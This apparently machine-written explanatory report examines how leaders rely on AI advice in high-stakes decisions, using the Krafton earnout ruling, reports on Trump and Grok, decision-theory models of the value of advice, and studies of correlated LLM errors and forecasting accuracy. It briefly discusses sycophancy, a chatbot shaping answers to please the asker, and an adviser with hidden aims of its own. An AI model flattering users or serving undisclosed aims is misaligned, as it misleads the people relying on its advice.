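# Relying on AI Advice in High-Stakes Strategic Decisions

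## What counts as relying on AI advice in a strategic decision?

A strategic decision is a choice among long-term courses of action with large, hard-to-reverse effects. Governments make such decisions when they escalate a crisis or hold back, companies make them when they buy a rival, and AI developers make them when they release a powerful technology. All three now consult large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text to answer questions and write analysis in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are well-known examples. Relying on an LLM means letting its output change the decision, which goes beyond consulting it and is different from trusting it. It can be hard to tell which of these has happened, as a real case shows.

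In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean video-game publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised an "earnout" of up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue passed a threshold. The contract left the studio's three leaders in operational control and let Krafton dismiss them only for cause. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery used internal messages and testimony to reconstruct what followed. In May 2025 Krafton's finance team projected that the studio's next game, Subnautica 2, would trigger a payment of $191.8 million in the base case, about twice the $93.5 million of enterprise value that Krafton's analysis compared it with. Changhan Kim, the chief executive, feared that paying would make him look like a pushover. On June 2 his head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned him that dismissing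 the three leaders for cause would probably not remove the earnout and could bring a lawsuit.

Kim then turned to ChatGPT, but complained to Park that it was also starting to answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He nevertheless followed the chatbot's suggestion to set up a task force, called "Project X", to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. He also got a strategy from ChatGPT in case there was no deal. Its main points were to tell fans the dispute was about quality and trust, lock down the publishing accounts, prepare legal materials, offer key staff retention packages, and mix hard and soft bargaining. Will found that over the next month Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations". It posted a message to fans on the studio's own website, took control of publishing on the online store Steam, and fired all three leaders on July 1. In March 2026 Will held that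 Krafton had breached the contract, reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that a settlement had ended the litigation.

ChatGPT's advice probably influenced Krafton CEO Kim's methods a good deal but hardly changed his aim. According to the ruling, he was already considering dismissals before he asked ChatGPT. ChatGPT suggested the task force, and Krafton's later steps closely match its list. Kim had also brought in the legal department by the end of May, so the ruling supports a more modest account than *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million bonus* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune news report that describes an executive bypassing his lawyers for a chatbot. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant chat logs, so nobody can now compare his questions with the answers.

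### What makes a decision strategic

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, describe strategic decisions in firms as high-stakes and unstructured, with many interacting parts and late, noisy feedback. They contrast these decisions with financial trading, where algorithms already accounted for over 78 per cent of decisions, and attribute that success to quantitative inputs that software can process efficiently. For governments and boards, it also matters a great deal that opponents react and that nobody can fully reverse the decision.

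Each feature makes advice harder to judge. A supermarket chain's weekly milk order, based on a software forecast of demand, has none of them. The forecast covers seven days, during which little about the world changes, and at the end of the week the manager counts the unsold cartons. By contrast, Krafton's plan had to hold up through a game launch, an earnout period that ran to the end of 2025 at the earliest, and very possibly a trial. Anyone checking that plan in June 2025 had to check assumptions about conditions that did not yet exist. The ruling came more than eight months after the dismissals, and it was a noisy signal about the advice because the result also depended on what Kim and his colleagues had put in writing, how they carried out each step, and how a judge read the word "dishonesty" in the contract.

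A track record would help, but strategic decisions are usually too rare to build one. It takes roughly 150 independent cases to distinguish an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who is right half the time, using a one-sided test with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A chain with 50 shops and a weekly forecast for each collects 150 forecasts in three weeks, though errors in neighbouring shops will not be wholly independent. A company that buys a rival every two years would need 300 years, and its early acquisitions would have little in common with its later ones.

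The studio's leaders responded to Krafton in a way that milk drinkers don't respond to a chain's milk order. They saw a takeover coming and began copying company files in June, and the representative of the former shareholders sued nine days after the dismissals. Advice that is accurate about an opponent's position today can therefore fail because acting on it changes that position. Mistakes can also be harder to correct. If an adviser's mistake leaves the chain with too much milk, it wastes one week's surplus and can correct the next order. In a takeover, there may be no later chance to use the lesson. The court could give the studio's chief executive his job back, but it could not restore the launch planned for August 2025.

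There is a further obstacle, which even patience does not remove. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, extends the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" to sort strategic questions into four levels:

1. What will happen if X continues?
2. What happens if we do X?
3. What would happen if we did Y instead?
4. What model of the world would make Z possible?

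The milk forecast answers a first-level question, and we can check it after a week. Whether Krafton would have done better to pay the earnout and support the launch is a third-level question. Nobody will observe that outcome, so even a complete history of what Krafton did cannot settle the comparison.

### Four uses of AI

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations, which they may accept or reject. An AI system can supply information, propose options, recommend one of them, or act on its own output. Each of these uses leaves people less to decide than the one before.

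In an example of the lightest use, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly shared an answer from Google's Gemini to support his position on whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). His office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

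Csaszar and colleagues gave an early demonstration of AI proposing options, using GPT-4, a 2023 model that current systems far surpass. They asked it for three events that could make business schools obsolete, then for a plan to survive one of them, which it gave in six points. When asked to attack a business school's plan for a billion-dollar donation, it produced 15 objections. Managers could pick from either list or ignore it. Krafton's "no-deal" strategy went further, since it set out what Kim should do. Trading algorithms go furthest. They place the orders themselves, while people set the limits beforehand and review the results afterwards. It is unclear how far a human operator's approval keeps military targeting systems from working the same way.

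*Can AI Do Strategy?* separates what an AI system could do from what an organisation lets it do, with one ladder for the reasoning a task demands and another for the discretion people grant. The essay predicts that AI will enter strategy where people can most easily measure its performance, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. If that is right, organisations will give AI the most discretion on decisions like the milk order, and whether they grant more will depend largely on how well they can measure its performance.

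The first two uses can still do harm, even though the person makes the choice. A minister who reads a two-page summary of a 300-page intelligence file cannot weigh a doubt that the summary left out, or notice that it is missing. A list of options similarly limits the choice, since people compare what is on the list. The summary of ChatGPT's strategy that Will quotes has five headings, and none of them includes the option of paying the earnout and letting the studio release its game. The omission follows from Kim's question, which was what to do if no deal came about, but it still meant that the document he passed to his head of strategy covered only ways of fighting.

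The person asking can also steer the answer through the wording of the question. Na Kyung-won, a South Korean lawmaker and critic of Lee, accused him of framing his question to get a favourable response, and said Gemini had also warned that one justification for the agency chiefs' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. Her complaint touches on sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It also raises the issue of chance, because the answer a leader publishes is only one of many the chatbot could have given. The Korea Times, citing the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, notes that chatbots can give different answers to identical questions.

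*Can AI Do Strategy?* has AI forecast, estimate effects, find analogies and recombine ideas, while people frame the problem and authorise the commitment. But an LLM that "surfaces" candidate actions has already done part of the framing, so this division of labour describes who authorises a decision more accurately than who shaped it.

### Trust, reliance and their errors

Reliance is the extent to which advice changes what a person decides. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, the willingness to be exposed to an adviser's errors. Either can exist without the other. A general may distrust a system but follow its advice because he has no time to consult another source, and a director may trust a chatbot but never use it when deciding how to vote.

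Reports about Donald Trump and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, show why trust in AI advice should be distinguished from reliance on it. The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* relays an account in TIME that rests on an unnamed official. According to that account, Trump spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 questioning Grok, including about how Venezuelans might react to the capture of their leader, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that many would welcome it. Trump ordered the capture in January, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) raises the question of reliance in its headline, but the account doesn't settle it. If the official is right, Trump consulted Grok and came to admire it, which is some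 evidence of trust. Showing reliance would require evidence that he would have decided differently, or at least with less confidence, had he never asked. The celebrations also offer only limited support for Grok's advice, because they bear on one prediction about the first days, and The Daily Beast points out that Venezuelans have yet to get free and fair elections.

Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance is following advice that a person should have rejected; under-reliance is rejecting advice that a person should have followed. Two tendencies help to produce them:

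- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. An analyst who copies a wrong troop count from an AI summary shows the first form. One who overlooks a convoy because no alert appeared shows the second.
- Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is evidence that it is better than the alternatives. A board that drops a forecasting model after one visible miss, and goes back to a director's hunches with a worse record, is a plain instance.

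Both can occur in one organisation, or in one person on different days. Refusing AI advice does not count as aversion if the AI has no better record than the people it would replace.

For advice in the form of a number, psychologists measure reliance with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

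Suppose a director first values a rival company at $400 million. An AI system estimates $600 million, and she settles on $450 million. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) ÷ (600 − 400) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight can also fall outside this range. It would be 1.2 if she went past the AI's estimate to $640 million, and −0.1 if she moved away from it to $380 million. If the advice equals her first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, although the agreement may have made her much more confident in that estimate.

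The formula measures how far someone moved toward the advice. Whether a quarter of the way was too far depends on how good the system's estimate was. The formula also requires a recorded first estimate. Experimenters ask for one before they show the advice, but executives rarely write one down, and many strategic choices are not numbers. For a choice between options, the nearest equivalent is how often people switch to the advised option after seeing the advice. Counting how often people agree with the advice is weaker evidence of reliance, because they may already have held the same view. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers have used such counts to measure both trust and reliance, which blurs the two ideas.

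Calibration is the match between an adviser's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated adviser gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. "Trust calibration", which Benk and Sokol discuss, is the match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. A user can still trust a perfectly calibrated forecaster far too much.

### Deciding what to do and deciding whose judgement to use

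Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Did she over-rely on the tool? The recommendation was correct about the distance, and she was right to believe that the tool could measure paths. The mistake was to ask which path was shorter, since shelter may matter more than distance in a thunderstorm.

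Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A first-order decision is about what to do, such as whether to go left or right, or whether to pay the earnout or take over the studio. A second-order decision is about how to make that choice, for instance by following a rule, moving in small reversible steps, or delegating to someone else. Taking an AI system's advice is a case of delegating. People often make second-order decisions in advance to save effort later, as when a board resolves that no contract dispute goes forward without outside counsel. Benk and Sokol add a third order above these, where the hiker's trouble started. It is the structure of the decision, meaning which goals, alternatives and criteria are in play.

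Benk and Sokol argue that over-reliance has a clear meaning only in "small worlds", where people know the possible states and consequences and know or could learn the probabilities. In "large worlds", people cannot list the possibilities, and their preferences may shift as they deliberate, partly because of the AI's output, so there is no known correct answer to score the advice against. They consider the objection that statistical decision theory can define the right amount of reliance precisely, and answer that it can do so only after someone has fixed the utilities and the options, which is most of the work in a strategic decision.

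They are right about the whole decision, but less so about its parts. A contract lawyer can check in an afternoon whether dismissing three executives would cancel an earnout. But no record of accurate answers to legal questions would qualify a chatbot to settle whether Krafton should have wanted to escape the earnout. Much of the advice that leaders get from LLMs mixes answers to both kinds of question in one fluent document, and a reader with good reason to trust the checkable part can end up trusting the rest too.

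Deference is the extreme case of delegation, in which an AI system's judgement settles a matter without an independent human check of its substance. Under that definition, Kim did not simply defer to ChatGPT, because Park had examined the central question and told him what she thought, and Krafton's lawyers worked on the letters that followed. His second-order decision was to follow the chatbot's plan, which served an aim he already had, despite a colleague's warning.

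## When does following advice improve a decision?

Krafton's chief executive followed ChatGPT's plan and lost in court, but one bad result does not show that following it was a mistake. Decision theorists judge the habit of following an adviser by its average result across the possible outcomes, given what the decision-maker knew at the time. A model with one choice and two states of the world is enough to work out when following advice improves that average, and by how much.

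A leader can act or hold. Acting gains b if conditions are good and loses L if they are bad. Holding brings 0. If p is her probability that conditions are good, the expected value of acting is

**p × b − (1 − p) × L**

and this is at least zero when

**p ≥ L ÷ (L + b)**

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the stakes, whereas evidence about the world changes p. If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is nine times the gain, as it might be for a military strike that could start a wider war, the threshold is 0.9. b and L measure how much the outcomes matter to the leader, so a leader who dreads a loss beyond its cost in money should use a larger L.

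### One adviser

Suppose the leader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that conditions are good. Her adviser, a person or an AI system, recommends "act" or "hold" and is right 85 per cent of the time, whether conditions are good or bad.

In the first case, the stakes are equal, with b = L = 1. Without advice she acts, because the 0.6 probability of good conditions is above the 0.5 threshold, and her expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Suppose she faces 100 such decisions, 60 with good conditions and 40 with bad. The adviser recommends acting in 51 of the good cases and 6 of the bad ones. If she follows every recommendation, she gains 51 and loses 6, an average of 0.45 per decision. The advice adds 0.25 per decision because she avoids 34 losses and misses 9 gains.

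If the loss rises to 9 and nothing else changes, the threshold becomes 0.9, so without advice she holds and gets 0. The adviser still recommends acting in 57 cases out of 100, and conditions are good in 51 of them, so an "act" recommendation raises her probability to 51 ÷ 57, or 0.895, just short of the threshold. Acting in all 57 cases would gain her 51 and lose her 54. She does best to hold regardless of the recommendation, so the advice is worth nothing by itself. A slightly more accurate adviser would change this result. One who was right six times in seven (85.7 per cent) would break even, and one who was right 90 per cent of the time would be worth 0.18.

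This way of valuing information, by comparing the best expected result with it and without it, goes back to the engineer Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). In *A Value for Information*, a declassified CIA article, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or of Soviet missile interceptors, because the answer would affect which collection systems to buy. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get from it. This value is never negative, because a person who uses information perfectly can always ignore it. It also can't exceed the value of knowing the true conditions for certain, which in the example is 0.40 with equal stakes and 0.60 when the loss is 9. The leader with more to lose therefore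 needs information more, but this adviser gives her none that she can use.

An adviser's overall accuracy is also not enough to determine whether the advice is worth following. A more cautious adviser than the one above might be right 79 per cent of the time when conditions are good and 94 per cent when they are bad. Over the same 100 cases, both advisers are right 85 times, and with equal stakes both give an expected value of 0.45. With a loss of 9, the cautious adviser's recommendations to act are still worth following, with an expected value of 0.26, because he rarely recommends acting in bad conditions.

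In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever the stakes. This is true when someone could imitate the worse source's output by adding random noise to the better one's. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he added that, with only two states of the world, the comparison depends only on the rates of the two kinds of error. Neither adviser here beats the other by that test. A leader who could gain more than she could lose would do slightly better with the even-handed one. A leader facing lopsided stakes therefore needs to know how often an AI system recommends acting when it should not, and the single accuracy score that developers usually report does not show this.

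### A second opinion

Suppose the leader with a loss of 9 adds another adviser who is also right 85 per cent of the time in either state, and whose errors are independent of the first adviser's. They agree on acting in about 43 of the 60 good cases (0.85 × 0.85 × 60) and in fewer than one of the 40 bad ones (0.15 × 0.15 × 40). When they do, the probability of good conditions is about 0.98, well above the threshold. If she acts only in those cases, her expected value is about 0.35, which is more than half of what certainty would bring, even though either adviser alone would be worth nothing to her. Amin and colleagues give a medical case with the same structure. For a disease that affects one person in a thousand, a single positive flag from a doctor or an AI system leaves the chance of disease at 6.5 per cent, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1 per cent.

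If the new adviser merely repeats the original one, the probability stays at 0.895 and the leader should still hold. If she mistakes the repetition for confirmation, she will believe the probability is 0.98 and expect to gain 0.35 per decision, but she will be losing 0.03.

| Expected value per decision, b = 1 | L = 1 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.20 | 0 |
| One adviser, right 85% of the time | 0.45 | 0 |
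| Two such advisers, one repeating the other | 0.45 | 0 |
| Two such advisers, independent errors | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Certainty about conditions | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Real advisers fall between these extremes. Suppose the new adviser copies the original one with probability r and otherwise judges independently, so that r is the correlation between their errors. When the loss is 9, the expected value of acting on their joint recommendation is

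**0.3525 − 0.3825 × r**

At r = 0.5 it is 0.16, less than half the value of independent advice. Above about 0.92 the leader is better off holding.

### How alike are AI models' errors?

The easiest way to get a second opinion on an LLM's answer is to ask the same LLM again. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested how often repeated answers that agree are correct, using hard science questions with four possible answers. Students had put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 50 times. When at least 80 per cent of the answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. In a small follow-up, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was asked each question ten times. It reached the same level of agreement on 88 per cent of questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 36 per cent of those. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, so the true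 error rates are probably somewhat lower.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched this reasoning on and off in two sizes of the open model Qwen3, so that nothing else about the model differed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. But the models were also wrong less often, and the share of questions they mostly got wrong shrank by a factor of 2.7. The net effect on majority voting was close to zero. A leader who asks a reasoning model the same question several times can therefore expect a right answer more often, but is less likely to catch a wrong one by seeing the answers disagree.

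Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. An early study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found that on one public leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, now outdated, that forecast the same 568 events. Using that figure as r in the worked example would cut the value of the joint recommendation from 0.35 to about 0.06.

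Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For k equally accurate sources whose errors all correlate by r, that number is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r). Three models at r = 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models would never raise the total above 1.3.

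Spiro takes the correlation of 0.77 as a sign that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", which is probably too strong. He measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored as 0 or 1. When an unlikely event occurs, all sensible forecasters have large errors in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Part of the correlation therefore comes from events that nobody could have foreseen. The correlation still limits how much averaging the forecasts can help, but it is weaker evidence that the models share misconceptions.

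Tests with fixed right answers avoid this problem, and newer ones still show heavy overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. A leader with a new question could not just use the best model, because identifying it takes an answer key.

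Choosing models for their differences brings some gain in accuracy. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, had five models forecast 113 events and searched for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among them. The best mix used four models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out worsened the mix's forecasts far more than leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, because its forecasts resembled the others' less. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the researchers work for a forecasting company and chose the best mix on the same questions they scored it on. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports a similar pattern. An algorithm that learned to combine 15 models gave more weight to those with unusual errors, but not to the more accurate ones.

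Agreement among three chatbots is much weaker support for a plan than agreement among three independent advisers. A useful second opinion has to come from a source that is competent and likely to make different mistakes from the first. A lawyer who reads the contract itself may be more useful for this than another LLM trained on much the same text.

### When the adviser has read the same file

An adviser's errors can also overlap with the leader's own. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and reads an intelligence report, right 85 per cent of the time, that points to good conditions. Her probability rises to 0.85. She then pastes the report into an LLM, which summarises it fairly and recommends acting. If she counts this as fresh evidence from an equally reliable source, her probability rises to 0.97 and she acts. But the summary gave her no new evidence, so the correct probability is still 0.85. With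 a gain of 1 if conditions are good and a loss of 9 if they are bad, her expected value from acting is 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50. She would have been better off without the summary, even though it was accurate.

Someone who ignores the overlap between their own information and an AI system's counts the same clues twice, an error psychologists and economists call correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues build this error into a formal model in which a person and an AI system each draw on a common pool of clues. The AI's marginal value is the value of both sets of clues together minus the value of the person's own. The benefit of consulting the AI is this marginal value minus a penalty for combining the two sets badly. When few of the clues overlap, even a person who ignores the overlap gains from the AI's advice. With more overlap, a weak AI system makes that person's decisions worse, and only a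 much more capable one makes up for the double counting. When the overlap is high, it is never best for that person to decide with the AI's help.

They also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant in a given field as AI improves, provided the pool of sources open to the AI does not change. This condition matters for strategy because users can change the pool. The overlap falls when a government gives an LLM thousands of diplomatic cables that no minister has time to read, and rises nearly to the maximum when a minister gives it only her own briefing. A minister therefore needs to know which of the system's sources she has not read, and she cannot learn this from its accuracy score.

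### Checking, waiting and smaller first steps

Checking advice takes time and money, and how much it helps depends on the stakes. An independent second adviser raises the expected value of the decision by less than 0.03 when the stakes are equal, and by 0.35 when the possible loss is 9. A check that costs 0.10 would therefore be worthwhile only in the second case.

The leader can avoid some checks by checking only recommendations that a dissent could overturn. When the loss is 9, only "act" is worth checking. If the original adviser recommends holding, a dissent from the other only brings her back to 0.6, and she holds anyway. With equal stakes, only "hold" is worth checking, because a dissent from "act" leaves her at 0.6, which is still above the threshold.

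Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, order a test first or do neither. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives the two probabilities that separate these options. Suppose that consulting the 85 per cent adviser in our example costs 0.05. With a loss of 9, he is worth consulting if the leader's own probability lies between about 0.64 and 0.97. Below that range she should hold, and above it she should act, without consulting him in either case. With equal stakes the range runs from 0.20 to 0.80. Our leader, at 0.6, should therefore consult him when the stakes are equal, but hold without consulting him when the loss is 9.

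Waiting can be worth more than advice. Suppose the loss is 9, conditions will become clear in three months, and moving then would still bring 0.7 of the original gain. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, more than acting today on the joint recommendation of two independent advisers. If the late gain fell below about 0.59 of the original, following the two advisers today would be better.

A smaller, reversible first step can do better still. Suppose the leader can begin with a tenth of the full commitment, which gains 0.1 in good conditions and loses 0.9 in bad ones. The trial reveals which conditions hold, and she then completes the move or withdraws. Her expected value without any advice is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.24, and the threshold for starting falls from 0.9 to 0.47. Because a mistake now does less damage, the moderately accurate adviser who was worthless for the full commitment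 becomes useful. If she starts the trial only when he recommends acting, her expected value rises to 0.46.

Leaders often cannot run a useful trial before making a strategic decision. A trial helps only if it gives a clear result in time and can be undone. An AI developer can withdraw a system that it offered to a few hundred testers, but not once they have copied the system's files. A partial mobilisation may provoke the attack it was meant to deter, and a rival may use the months spent waiting for a trial's result to prepare.

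### Where the model breaks

The least certain number in the example is the adviser's 85 per cent accuracy. With a loss of 9, the choice depends on whether the true figure is above or below 85.7 per cent. Measuring accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 4,900 scored cases, and an unprecedented crisis has none. The leader has to borrow a figure from other tasks and guess how well it applies to this one. If the adviser is really right 60 per cent of the time, an "act" recommendation raises her confidence that acting is right to only 0.69. At 95 per cent, it raises it to 0.97. She also needs to know how the adviser's errors relate to her own and to other advisers'. Amin and colleagues accept that people rarely have such detailed knowledge.

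An LLM may also have supplied the inputs that the model treats as the leader's own. Suppose it helped her estimate the damage from failure and put the loss at 8, where a careful study would have put it at 9. The threshold falls to 0.889, so she now acts on the same "act" recommendation at 0.895, even though the evidence for good conditions hasn't changed. Her starting probability of 0.6 may come from an earlier conversation with the same system, in which case she is counting its judgement twice. The calculation also leaves out any option that nobody listed, such as paying the earnout in Krafton's case. Finally, it assumes that the adviser reports its honest best judgement, because "act" carries less information when the adviser has aims of its own.

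Benk and Sokol object that the theory gives precise answers only once someone has fixed the options and the payoffs, and their objection is strongest here. It is a good reason not to treat 0.895 as a fact about the world, but a weaker reason to skip the calculation. A leader who does the calculation learns that her choice changes somewhere between a loss of 8 and a loss of 9, and that she should find out where the loss estimate came from before she asks another chatbot whether to act.

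## How good is AI at strategic analysis?

How much leaders should rely on an AI system depends on how often it is right about decisions like theirs. Researchers have measured AI's accuracy on several strategic tasks, but a good score on one task is often weak evidence of accuracy on another. For example, a model's success at predicting which of two new gadgets will raise more money doesn't show that it can advise a company on whether to make either of them.

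*Can AI Do Strategy?* divides strategic questions into four levels, which are useful for seeing what each result covers. Level 1 is prediction, and level 2 is estimating what a familiar action would cause. Level 3 covers actions that a firm has never tried. Apple worked at this level when it inferred from the success of its own smartphone chips that in-house chips would improve its laptops too. Level 4 is building a new model of how things could work, as Sam Walton did when he gave Walmart a new geographic layout that solved a supply-chain problem.

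It is easy to mistake a level 1 answer for a level 2 answer. In one of the essay's examples, the delivery company DoorDash might notice that customers with discount coupons order more and decide to hand out more coupons. Suppose it has mostly sent them to regular customers. In a given week, 40 per cent of coupon holders order, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else, but 35 per cent of the holders would have ordered anyway. The coupons then raised the share of holders who ordered by 5 percentage points, not 30, so a forecaster who looks only at who holds a coupon will predict orders well but give bad advice about coupons.

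Evidence is also scarcer at the higher levels, because a new business model produces data only after someone pays to launch it. Most of the solid evidence about AI is therefore about prediction.

### Predicting what will happen

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), tested prediction using Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to new projects. The researchers sampled 30 US technology projects that had launched after the models' training data ended, and collected the forecasts while fundraising was still under way, so no model could have memorised the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking. They gave the same task and information to 346 managers with experience of evaluating business alternatives. Three investors with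 MBAs also ranked all the projects, under supervision and without technology.

The human forecasters' rankings correlated with the ranking by money raised at between 0.04 and 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Several leading models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79 per cent of the 435 pairs in the right order, against roughly 60 per cent for the strongest human forecaster and 50 per cent for a coin toss. Developers have since released stronger models than any in the test.

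The design is good because nobody knew the outcomes, but the sample was only 30 projects, so a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.52 to 0.87. Selecting the top scorer from many models after seeing the results also somewhat overstates that model's accuracy. The managers came from an online recruitment service, so the comparison does not show how the models would do against people with long records of accurate forecasting.

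The researchers overstate how broadly their result applies. They compare it to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory in 1997, and one of their criteria for such a milestone is that nobody can easily dismiss the result as narrow. A Kickstarter campaign ends within weeks, its outcome is a sum of money, and the project page contains nearly everything an outsider can know. A board considering a takeover, by contrast, has private information that no model has seen, and the target's managers will respond to its offer.

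Forecasting tournaments have a similar limitation, because organisers can only score questions that have a deadline and a clear answer. They can ask "Will this government fall by December?" but not "Would sanctions make this government more willing to negotiate?" Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for AI tools from a research organisation, rates current AI forecasting systems as comparable to strong human performers. It adds that base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, help least with some of the most important questions. LLMs also often fail to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. A high average score in a tournament could therefore hide poor forecasts on the few questions that a strategist most needs answered.

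An accurate model doesn't automatically make its user more accurate. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis et al., 2026) found that access to an LLM did not significantly improve people's predictions in a start-up evaluation task with 348 participants.

### Predicting how investors will receive a takeover

Takeovers are closer to the decisions in this report's opening cases, and there are enough of them to train a model on. In *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026) used machine-learning models, rather than an LLM, to predict how the stock market would react to acquisition announcements. Their data covered 13,237 acquisitions by listed US companies between 1976 and 2022. They trained the models on the earliest 10,590 and tested them on the latest 2,647, which date from 2012 onwards. The models had 286 inputs for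 each deal, including features of the buyer, the target, the deal and the business environment. Training finds how much weight the market gave each input in past deals, and the models apply those weights to new ones.

Managers chose deals with some skill. The deals they made had better predicted market reactions, on average, than deals the researchers put together at random. But buyers could have captured more value by making only the deals with a positive predicted reaction. The further the market's actual reaction was from the prediction, in either direction, the longer companies took to complete the deal. Qu and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that managers gathered more information after a surprise.

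The study compares the deals that managers made with the subset that a model would have kept. *Can AI Do Strategy?* presents this as evidence that machine learning can outperform human decision-makers, but the comparison supports a narrower claim, because managers may have had private information or aims other than pleasing investors on the day of the announcement. Qu and colleagues defend the market's reaction as a measure of value because it pools the judgements of many investors, but it is still a forecast, made before the merger, of how the merged company will do.

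The study also illustrates the gap between levels 1 and 2. The data include only acquisitions that managers chose and completed, so the models learned what tends to follow when managers see a reason to buy. A board that bought a company only because a model predicted a good reaction would be acting differently from the buyers in the data, much as DoorDash would be if it sent coupons to people who rarely order.

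### Writing and ranking strategies

A start-up's business plan proposes actions the company has not yet tried, so writing one belongs mainly at level 3. Csaszar and colleagues' 2024 paper, which also describes using GPT-4 to attack a business school's plan, reports an early experiment with ten plans submitted to a European accelerator, a programme that gives start-ups money and training. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the sections on the solution, the market and how to reach customers. They also corrected the grammar and spelling in the entrepreneurs' own plans, so that writing errors would not decide the comparison with GPT-3.5's versions.

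They then recruited 250 people with investment experience, who each rated one version of every plan without knowing who or what had written it. The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, which is a small difference. If an AI plan and a human plan were picked at random, the AI plan would score higher about 54 times in 100. Nearly all of the difference came from plans the accelerator had rejected.

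| Difference between the AI version and the entrepreneur's version | All ten plans | Five rejected plans | Five accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, in standard deviations | +0.14 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Would recommend acceptance, percentage points | +5 | +7 | +3 |
| Would like an introduction, percentage points | +3 | +8 | −2 |
| Stated likelihood of investing, on a 100-point scale | +2.6 | +5.9 | −0.8 |

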